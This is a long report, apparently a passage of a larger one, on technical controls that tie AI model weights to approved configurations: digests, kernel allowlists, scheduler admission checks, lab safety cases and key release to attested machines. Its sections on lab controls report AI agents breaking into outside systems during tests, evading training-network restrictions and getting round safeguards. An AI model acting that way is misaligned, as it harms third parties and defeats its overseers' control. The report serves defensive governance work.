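Maruseac advises verifying a model every time it is used, which takes time when the file is large. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that computing a SHA-256 digest of a 100 GB model takes several minutes on a central processing unit (CPU), a computer's general-purpose processor. Gan and Ghodsi measured up to 26 seconds on a CPU for the 8.6 GB language model GPT2-XL, depending on the formula. At that rate, a 100 GB model would take about five minutes.

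Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, also estimate that checking 10,000 model variants averaging 50 GB would take 50 to 100 hours. That is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB, which doesn't agree with their other estimate. By either estimate, the delay hardly matters for a server that loads one model and runs it for a week, but it matters much more to an operator who switches between variants all day or starts new servers whenever demand rises.

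Ordinary SHA-256 is slow on large files because each step needs the result of the one before. A Merkle tree allows most of the hashing to run in parallel. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of GPU threads each compute the digest of a different block before combining the results in pairs. The root of such a tree differs from the ordinary digest of the file, so the manifest has to specify the method and block size.

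On a workstation GPU, Sentry's fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. SHA-256 gained less than other hash functions because modern CPUs have special instructions for it, but it still ran up to 52 times as fast on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip. That speedup would cut four minutes to about five seconds, which fits Spoczynski and Melara's claim that moving the work to a GPU reduces the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds.

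However, GPT2-XL was the largest model that Gan and Ghodsi tested, and it fits easily on one GPU. A 100 GB model exceeds the 48 to 80 GB of memory that Spoczynski and Melara give for high-end GPUs, so the system has to process it in pieces or spread it across several chips. Copying 100 GB to a GPU alone takes about three seconds at 32 GB per second. The server has to copy the model anyway to use it, so the extra time for a check at loading looks acceptable.

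### From the checked file to the code that runs

The weights a machine checks may differ from the weights it runs. If the CPU checks the weights and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker with access to GPU memory can alter them before the model answers its first request. Sentry shortens the time between check and use by computing the digest after the weights reach GPU memory. But Gan and Ghodsi, who developed Sentry, assume that the person running the check is honest. A control that must restrain the machine's operator can't rely on that assumption, which is one reason to combine digests with attestation and key release.

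The weights also need code to run them. A program on the CPU sends the GPU a stream of smaller programs, called kernels, along with the number of threads that should run each one. According to *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), the GPU's runtime software doesn't verify that a kernel is the intended one. The paper proposes a separate allowlist of kernel digests and thread counts for each place in the CPU program that launches a kernel.

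This catches more than a single list of approved kernels would. Suppose a robot has several approved vision models, and an attacker makes it run the wrong one, which reports "no obstacle" for almost everything. That model's kernel is genuine, so it would pass a check against a single list. WarpGuard's design would flag it because its digest isn't approved for the place in the program that should launch the obstacle detector. The design would also flag an altered kernel, whose digest is on no list, and a genuine kernel with the wrong number of threads.

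WarpGuard also follows kernels as they run, because malformed input can make an intact kernel jump to the wrong instructions. GPU threads work in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together, so one thread can keep the log for its group. The researchers reproduced a known attack that diverts a kernel from a routine that adds 1 to one that adds 10. Both routines were in the approved code, but WarpGuard detected the jump between them because it was not on the map of permitted paths.

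Such close monitoring slows models down considerably. In tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices, eight vision models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when WarpGuard logged each function that the kernels entered, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it logged every block of instructions. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code. Tracing hardware built into CPUs can do similar work with less than 5% overhead, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent. Checking only the launches should add much less overhead, since it happens once per kernel rather than throughout its execution.

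The prototype doesn't yet enforce the launch lists. It records each launch and prints a summary, and a person has to look for violations. It also computes kernel digests with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit formula that doesn't resist forgery, so a real control would need to replace it. Some AI software, including the widely used PyTorch, can generate new kernels while it runs. WarpGuard doesn't cover these because they can't be listed beforehand.

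Even a complete version would not replace the digest of the weights. Two language models with the same architecture can use identical kernels, so if someone swapped one model's weights for the other's, every launch would still look correct.

### When two configurations count as the same

Exact digests are often too strict. Operators routinely compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. This saves memory and usually changes the model's answers little, but it gives the weights a new digest. Spoczynski and Melara point out that every round of fine-tuning, compression or pruning (removing less important weights) requires a new digest and a new signature. They describe a company with thousands of fine-tuned variants, several compressed versions, regional adaptations and experimental builds.

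Exact digests are also too loose when the manifest leaves out something important. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes each game state to the model and determines what it can remember between moves. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

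The two headline scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings ("max" for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%), but the full results show that effort accounts for little of the gap.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

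With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra still beat its best Standard score by 34 percentage points. A spending cap wouldn't have revealed the stronger configuration either, because the 99.9% run cost less (about $19,000) than the 62.7% run (about $26,000).

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, already used both settings, so the official test had measured a weaker configuration than the one available to customers.

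OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model deserved a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found the same kind of gap. This is strong evidence that memory settings can matter as much as a new model, although puzzle games do not measure danger. A manifest that covered the weights, prompt and classifiers but omitted these settings would treat the 62.7% and 99.9% systems as identical. People also overlook such differences. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, acknowledges that the site's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

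Adding the harness to the manifest is hard because customers often write their own harnesses and run them on their own computers. The developer can't compute a digest of software it never sees. It can only control what its servers offer, for example by listing whether they preserve reasoning between requests.

The simplest way to decide whether two configurations are the same is to require an exact match. A machine can apply this rule without judgement, and an operator can't dispute the result. The drawback is that every acceptable combination of components needs its own approval. If each of the eight components in the toy manifest had three acceptable versions, there would be 6,561 possible configurations, each with its own root digest. Approving the components separately would need only 24 entries, but it would also permit combinations that nobody had reviewed, such as public access with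 Mythos 5.1's safeguards.

Approving a range of changes in advance reduces paperwork. The manifest could fix the weights and classifiers, allow any system prompt from a signed list, and let tools be removed but not added. Sentry can compute a digest for each layer of a model, which lets a machine confirm that fine-tuning changed only certain layers. For compression, the approver could sign the compression program instead of its output. If that program always produces the same result from the same weights, the machine can run it and compare the digests.

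A small change to a file can have a large effect on behaviour. Retraining only a few layers might weaken a model's safeguards, and the layer digests would show which layers changed but not what the change did. The results for Astra also show that it is risky to approve a range for each setting separately. With the Standard harness, reasoning effort moved the score between 17.5% and 62.7%, while with the Provider Adapter it barely affected the score. Turning effort down from "low" to "none" doubled the Standard score, so an approver can't assume that a lower setting makes a model less capable.

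Alternatively, any change to the manifest could trigger a fixed set of tests, and the approver would sign the new version if the results stayed within agreed limits, much as the FDA's predetermined change control plans allow for medical software. This checks behaviour directly, but the results depend on the configuration tested. If a regulator allowed public release only below 70% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would pass with the Standard harness at every effort level and fail with the Provider Adapter at every level. The tests would therefore have to use the strongest configuration that the permission allows, including harnesses that customers might build.

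Testing everything after every update would also be expensive. ARC Prize's runs with Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so testing ten updates a month at $20,000 per test would cost $200,000 a month for this benchmark alone.

Combining the three is probably best. The admission check would accept only exact matches, so the machine would never have to determine whether a change is harmless. Before someone signs a new manifest, the approved range and the tests would determine how much scrutiny it needs. A compressed copy from an approved program might need only a short set of tests, while a change to how the model keeps its reasoning would need the full set, even if it altered only one line.

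## Admission checks inside a developer's or cloud provider's own systems

The easiest place to check a manifest is the scheduler that assigns chips in a data centre, because the company can change the scheduler's software and large jobs already pass through it. Google has published a detailed account of such a check in its data centres. AI developers have published far less about how they determine which jobs their clusters run.

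### From reviewed code to a running job

Google's scheduler, Borg, runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes the system as of May 2024, says the binary authorization check is meant to stop an employee acting alone, or an intruder using an employee's account, from accessing user data.

Suppose the developer that fine-tunes a model for the seed company used the same machinery. An engineer writes the training script, and at least one other engineer must approve it before it enters the shared code repository. A build system that the engineers can't interfere with turns the script into a program and packs it, with the files it needs, into a sealed bundle called a container image. The build system also signs a certificate of origin, called provenance, which lists the source code, the outside libraries,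 the build settings and the digest of the result. Anyone who later finds the program on a server can use the provenance to trace it back to the reviewed code.

The job request names the container image and the settings to start it with. Those settings need as much review as the code, since changing one could point the same script at a different dataset. Google's default policy therefore requires both code and configuration to have been reviewed. Each team writes the policy for its own service, but changing a policy is a code change, so someone else has to review it.

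When the request arrives, Borg's central controller checks with Binary Authorization whether the job meets the policy. If it doesn't, the job won't start, even if the person who submitted it has permission to run jobs. If it does, the controller gives the job a cryptographic certificate that proves its identity to other services. A developer could use these identities to restrict access to its checkpoints, so that an engineer who started the script on a machine outside the system couldn't load the weights.

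Borg also considers a job's quota when scheduling it. The seed company's manifest has a ceiling of 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On 64 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, the job would take about 33 minutes, or 35 chip-hours. A team with a quota of 10,000 chip-hours a week could run it 288 times a week. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that a since-revoked US order required developers to report a run once it reached 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take the same team more than 130 years. So a quota can stop a small team from quietly training a frontier model, but it can't prevent a small job from training on virology data instead of field trials. To prevent that, a second person has to check the data and the objective and sign the manifest.

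Once the job is running, Google keeps a record of its code and configuration. At least once a day, a separate process checks running jobs against the latest policies. If a job no longer complies, the process alerts the team that owns it but does not stop the job. The seed company's job would usually finish before that check ran.

Google makes an exception for iterative development of machine-learning code, which it says doesn't lend itself to human review before deployment. It says it uses alternative controls there but doesn't describe them. The exception is understandable, because researchers may change a training script many times a day. But it leaves the best-documented admission check as good evidence for controlling how a finished model is served, and much weaker evidence for controlling training.

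### Dry runs and emergency overrides

A new check is likely to block some legitimate work. Engineers at Google Cloud began with policies in dry-run mode, which let them see existing problems without disrupting live services. Inside Google, a service that doesn't handle sensitive data can have a policy that only requires its code to be traceable. Some services can also opt out of blocking with a justification, and then get only the daily check. These audit-only arrangements help a company find mistakes in its policies, but they would report a training run's violation only after the new weights existed.

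Google also has an emergency override. During an outage, a developer can add a flag that makes Borg accept unreviewed code. The developer has to give a reason, and the system saves a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The override also lets code run if Binary Authorization itself fails and would otherwise block everything.

Cloud customers can buy a version of the check for their own jobs. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes its override, a "breakglass" flag that admits a job that violates policy and marks it in the audit log. The customer can set this flag, which makes sense when the customer wants protection from mistakes or from its own staff. A cloud provider that wanted to restrict what its tenants train would have to control both the policy and the override itself.

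A frontier training run probably doesn't need an override, because it can wait and resume from its last checkpoint, whereas an hour's outage of a service harms its users. A developer could allow an override for restoring the last approved version of a public model but not for starting a new training run.

### What the AI developers say they do

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of the most advanced models inside the companies that build them appeared to be absent. A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The security half of those rules is meant to prevent theft of model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls the company added.

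An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. This resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but it controls who can reach the weights rather than which jobs can start. Anthropic's software allowlist blocks less sophisticated malware on employees' work devices, and Anthropic doesn't present it as a list of permitted training runs.

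Limits on outbound data exploit the large size of model weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight. A thief could send that out in 19 minutes at one gigabit per second, but would need 13 days at one megabit per second, which gives the security team far longer to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and didn't give the rates.

Other parts of the ASL-3 report describe controls that are closer to an admission check. Anthropic requires extra reviews and signed changes for some of its most sensitive code. It verifies signatures on its builds using SLSA, an open specification that includes key ideas from Google's system. Partners that host its models must have approval controls for model deployments.

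However, Anthropic left "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, meaning people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These are largely the people who could start an unapproved run. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind these rules. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026 and commits the company to publish a safety roadmap with graded goals, along with regular risk reports that outside experts will review under certain conditions, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge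 to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A scheduler could block any run that lacks a signed safeguards report, but it can't determine how large the company's lead is.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran something close to a manual allowlist. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It built a more restricted route and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes. In August a significant number of workloads were still waiting for their computing environments to meet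 the new standard. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

### OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour.

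Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. They would include a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. This is stricter than OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has been rewriting since August. Under that framework, an advisory group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

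The guidelines also cover what happens during a run, according to The Indian Express. People and AI agents would both check the training data. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block the run. They would keep transcripts of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. This rule is the most like an admission check, because it can stop a run without anyone having to act.

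Developers should also be able to find every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating data or scoring another model's answers. This would be fairly simple if each run's manifest listed the digests of its starting checkpoint, data and scoring model. Searching for the misaligned model's digest would find the runs that had used it directly. Searching for the digests of the checkpoints and data those runs produced would then find the next generation of runs.

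OpenAI's proposal uses the word "continuing", so a single approval at the start of a run wouldn't be enough. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP might need ten approvals, each covering 10²⁵ FLOP. Between these stages, the cluster would save a checkpoint and wait for a new manifest signed by every manager with a veto. One absent manager could stop the run, so each would need a deputy with a separate key.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to release. The company had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. These rules constrain OpenAI's staff, but they become technical controls only where the scheduler checks for the reviewers' signatures and refuses the job if one is missing.

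In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi doubted that OpenAI's proposals would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put the company far ahead of where it was. One reason for doubt is that a safety case relies on tests, which miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the existing evaluations hadn't captured.

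### Two failures of configuration

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process for such edits.

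xAI had a review process, but its servers evidently loaded a prompt that had not passed it. Under Google's default policy, the prompt would have counted as configuration, and the job would not have started until someone other than the person who made the change had reviewed it. Someone could still have used the emergency override, but that would have alerted the security team immediately. A check on the weights alone would not have detected the change, because it was to the prompt.

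xAI promised extra checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The extra checks are the part that could have prevented the incident, though the statement didn't explain how they would work. The monitoring team would only shorten the next one. Publication lets outsiders read a prompt, but they can't tell from GitHub whether the server is using it.

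In 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The models breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026). The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model.

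Whatever the exact error was, the evaluations could reach systems outside Anthropic. If the approved settings blocked that access and someone later enabled it, an admission check that covered the network settings would have blocked the job. But if the reviewer had approved the wrong settings, the digests would have matched and the evaluation would have run. Catching that mistake requires testing the environment itself. Before loading the model, the scheduler could run a harmless program that tries to reach an outside address, and continue only if every attempt failed.

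In October 2026 the American standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA recommended something similar in voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA describes the practices in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the agencies use.) The agencies recommend that, before restarting agents after an incident, operators confirm that the monitors, logs, shutdown mechanisms and lists of permitted outside connections all work. They also recommend that operators start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

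A test like this covers only the routes that someone thought of. In September, after OpenAI had spent weeks tightening restrictions on its clusters, one of its agents used a gap in the internet restrictions during training to query a public chatbot. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environments, which should find more gaps than a fixed list of tests.

### Approval at the pace of automated work

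Human approval also has to keep up with the number of jobs. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 AI agents running at once on one internal platform. If each agent submitted one job an hour and each job took five minutes to review, the company would need 2,500 reviewers on duty at a time. In practice, reviewers would start approving requests without reading them, much as the airmen at Minot stopped checking the missiles.

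Reviewers could reduce their workload by approving types of job. A reviewer would sign a template that fixes the starting checkpoint, the permitted datasets, the network settings and a compute ceiling, and the scheduler would admit any job that fits. If 99% of the jobs fitted a template, 300 an hour would still need individual review, enough to occupy 25 reviewers. But a mistake in one template could let thousands of bad jobs through before anyone noticed. Agents could also split a large piece of work into many small jobs that each fit, so the scheduler would have to count the compute used by all the agents working for the same person or project against one quota.

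AI models can do some of the reviewing. By May 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. This is reasonable for a spelling fix, but a model that reviews its own code is likely to miss the same problems it missed when writing it. Even rare misbehaviour adds up across many agents. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 got round safeguards in less than 0.01% of completions. At just under that rate, 30,000 agents each producing 100 completions a day would get round safeguards almost 300 times a day. An agent should therefore never hold a key that can approve its own job or change a template.

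Companies can also let jobs start and then monitor them. OpenAI's monitoring system examines every token that a model produces and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. An hour is a short delay in a training run that lasts months, but the seed company's 33-minute job could have finished before anyone decided to stop it.

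It is probably sensible to let software admit small jobs that fit signed templates, and to require human signatures for large runs, new objectives, wider network access and changes to the templates. These requests are rarer, so people can spend days reviewing them.

### When the operator is the one to restrain

All these checks protect a company from its employees, its agents and intruders, but they don't protect anyone from the company itself, which writes the policy, holds the override and can replace the scheduler. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI models in use and found that 15 already rest on technology in commercial production. That readiness assumes the operator cooperates. He judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, since a second rater checked only seven of them. Still, for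 software that the operator administers, it is hard to dispute that the mechanisms are inadequate against such a state.

The same problem affects the thresholds that would trigger a new approval. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company would base these levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. Perplexity is attractive for automatic enforcement because a computer can calculate it during a run and pause the run at the agreed value. But OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist also acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture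 improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

Outside auditors can help check a developer's internal systems. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to work inside the company. They can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

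For now this scrutiny depends on the companies' consent. The American practices are voluntary. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warns that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, but does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

An auditor with access to the scheduler's log could compare each job with its manifest. The scheduler could send the auditor a root digest of the day's entries every night, so that any later change to them could be detected. But a job that bypassed the scheduler would leave no entry. The auditor would have to account for every chip the company owns to find such a job, unless the chips could run only approved jobs and the encrypted weights could be decrypted only for those jobs.

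## Releasing model weights only to approved machines and software

A job that bypasses the scheduler still needs model weights. If the developer encrypts the weights and sends the decryption key only to machines that prove they have loaded approved software, an unapproved job can't read the weights. Key release also works on other people's computers, where the developer doesn't control the scheduler.

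The weights have to be readable somewhere, because a model computes with their actual values. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by computing on encrypted data, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), judges it too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. The practical substitute is a trusted execution environment (TEE). Early versions had little protected memory and needed specially written programs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that newer confidential virtual machines run ordinary software while hiding it from the operator. Google Cloud, Azure and Tencent rent them out.

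### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose the seed company wants to run its fine-tuned model on its own servers, and the developer agrees as long as the company never holds readable weights. The developer encrypts the 140 GB file with a 256-bit key and gives the key to a key broker, a server that controls which machines receive it. The encrypted file can then pass through ordinary storage. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes packing the model into an encrypted container image that cannot be used until it reaches an attested environment.

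When the company's server starts, a security chip called a trusted platform module computes a digest of each program that loads and combines it with the result so far. The final result is the server's measurement. With the toy rule from the manifest example (multiply by 7, add the new digest, keep the last three digits), firmware with digest 214, an operating system with digest 530 and a serving program with digest 689 give 214, then 028, then 885. If someone alters the operating system so that its digest is 531, the measurement is 892.

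The server requests a challenge from the broker, a random number valid for one launch. The hardware signs a statement containing the challenge, the measurement and a public key that the server just generated inside its protected memory. If the policy requires a GPU, the GPU also supplies signed evidence. The broker confirms that the certificates are genuine and unrevoked, that the challenge is the one it just issued, and that the measurement is on the approved list. It should also refuse an environment in debug mode, where an operator could watch the program run. The broker then encrypts the model key with the server's public key, so that only that environment can decrypt it.

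This last step stops an operator who forwards the challenge to someone else's approved server and returns its genuine reply. The broker would accept the reply, but the operator would receive an encrypted key that only the other server could decrypt.

| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the weights | A copied file is unreadable without the key | Unencrypted copies elsewhere, such as backups |
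| Issue a challenge | The reply is new | Whether the reply is honest |
| Sign the measurement | A genuine hardware key vouches for this software | Whether the software is safe, and whether someone has stolen the hardware key |
| Compare with the policy | The signers approved this software | Whether they judged well, and whether the policy is current |
| Seal the key | Only the attested environment can open it | What the software does with the weights afterwards |

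A program whose approved code includes a function for exporting weights would pass every check and could still export them. The developer therefore has to review the source code and confirm that the program on the server was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and compares the results. Otherwise, whoever controls the build could add a hidden way to copy the weights or the users' data.

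### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for this kind of key release. It is a developer preview with a specification, a Python toolkit and a set of tests, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. OPAQUE designed it for developers whose customers insist on running valuable models on infrastructure they control, where a contract alone can't stop them from copying the weights.

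Most confidential AI products protect the customer's data, while WCM uses similar hardware to protect the model from the customer. For example, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a service called Model Vault that keeps customers' data hidden from Cohere and the cloud provider. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that an outside service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the attestation before the customer sends any data. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere also plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data.

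In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes a manifest that identifies a model's weights and carries a policy listing the approved software measurements and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and a custodian, who operates the key broker, both sign the manifest. It can also link to an OpenSSF signature, which shows who published the weights. The broker stores the identity of the manifest it trusts because otherwise a customer could write a more permissive policy, sign it with its own keys and present that instead.

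Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if only software rules protect the broker, anyone other than the model's owner who controls it could bypass those rules and decrypt any weights they obtained. The customer therefore can't safely be its own custodian.

In Siddique's run of the public example, the broker released a key to a server that reported the approved measurement and refused a server that reported a different one. Both servers were simulated, and the example runs the broker and the server in a single Python process with invented hardware evidence and a placeholder key. It loads no model weights and uses no protected memory, so it can't show whether an operator could read the weights.

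WCM's 91 conformance tests have the same limitation. All of them use synthetic certificates and none checks the cryptography of GPU evidence, so a toolkit could pass all 91 and still accept a forged GPU attestation. The tests cover manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the ancestry of derived models, with 32 tests at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth.

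OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. These runs would be much better evidence than the public example, but OPAQUE is the only source Help Net Security cites for them. The company also says that two independent builds of its toolkit matched across 5,948 files. This helps users confirm that the toolkit comes from its published source, but it doesn't test the hardware. Before relying on WCM, a developer would have to repeat the exchange on the customer's machine.

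### Tying the key to a whole configuration

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the protected program be a small loader that can run many models. Such a loader rarely changes, so it is easier to review, but its measurement is the same whichever model it runs. A broker that checked only the loader and the weights couldn't distinguish Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1. The loader would also have to check the system prompt, classifiers and settings against a signed manifest before using the key.

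*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a similar system. Omega measures the models, adapters and prompts that an AI agent depends on and combines their digests into one attested identity. It reuses earlier measurements of the hardware and basic software, so adding an adapter doesn't require measuring everything again.

Anthropic has suggested that its loader might one day require a signature from a safety classifier before running inference. Removing the classifier from such a system would stop the model from producing answers.

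### Anthropic's loader and the cost of protection

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a loader that runs in a separate virtual machine, decrypts the weights, sends them to the AI chip and returns encrypted results. Most of the inference server stays outside the protected boundary, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. Anthropic's design applies this review rule when the weights are decrypted, whereas Google's scheduler applies a comparable rule when a job starts.

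In June 2025 Anthropic said methods for sharing encrypted memory with an AI chip were not yet well established. Until they were, it planned to rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into virtual machines. It said the work was at an early stage and did not commit to a product. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on confidential serving, also describes what Anthropic published as a high-level design.

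Some AI chips, including NVIDIA's H100, have protected memory, but renting one doesn't secure the rest of the system. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports that no off-the-shelf code existed for protecting a conversation from a laptop to an H100 running in confidential mode, so the researchers wrote a prototype.

Confidential virtual machines also slow software down. Bodea and colleagues measured about 18 seconds to start one, which is trivial for a server that runs for a week but adds 30% to the running time of an agent that works for one minute. Confidential machines made 28% fewer small random reads from storage per second than ordinary virtual machines (273,000 compared with 380,000). Writes fell by 16%. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, each in its own confidential machine, the slowest 1% waited at least 38 seconds to be scheduled. Omega avoids much of this overhead by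 putting many agents in one confidential machine, and Bodea and colleagues report that it matches the performance of unprotected systems.

Those figures may not apply to the largest models, which run across many GPUs. The GPUs constantly exchange partial results, so the connections between them need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude these connections from the scope of their design.

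Customers who want privacy could help pay for the protection. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, points out that when one protected environment holds both the weights and users' queries, stealing the weights requires breaking the protections that guard the queries. It estimates a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027.

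### Where the broker runs

An attacker may find it easier to edit the broker's policy than to defeat the hardware. The most convenient broker is a cloud provider's own key management service. But an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage, add themselves to the key policy and decrypt the weights. The cloud provider could also bypass the policy.

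A developer can instead run the broker on its own machine, but must then build a secure key server and protect its connection to the outside. A broker inside a trusted execution environment can generate the key there and keep it there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that requires this isolation at its two highest security levels, meant to withstand state-backed attackers. For particularly dangerous models, they suggest keeping the broker offline except when someone needs to load the weights. They also suggest logging every decryption so that staff can trace illicit ones.

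Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which other organisations check the trusted code and run independent key servers. Those organisations could then refuse to unlock a configuration that the developer wanted to run. A scheduler under the developer's control can't give outsiders this power.

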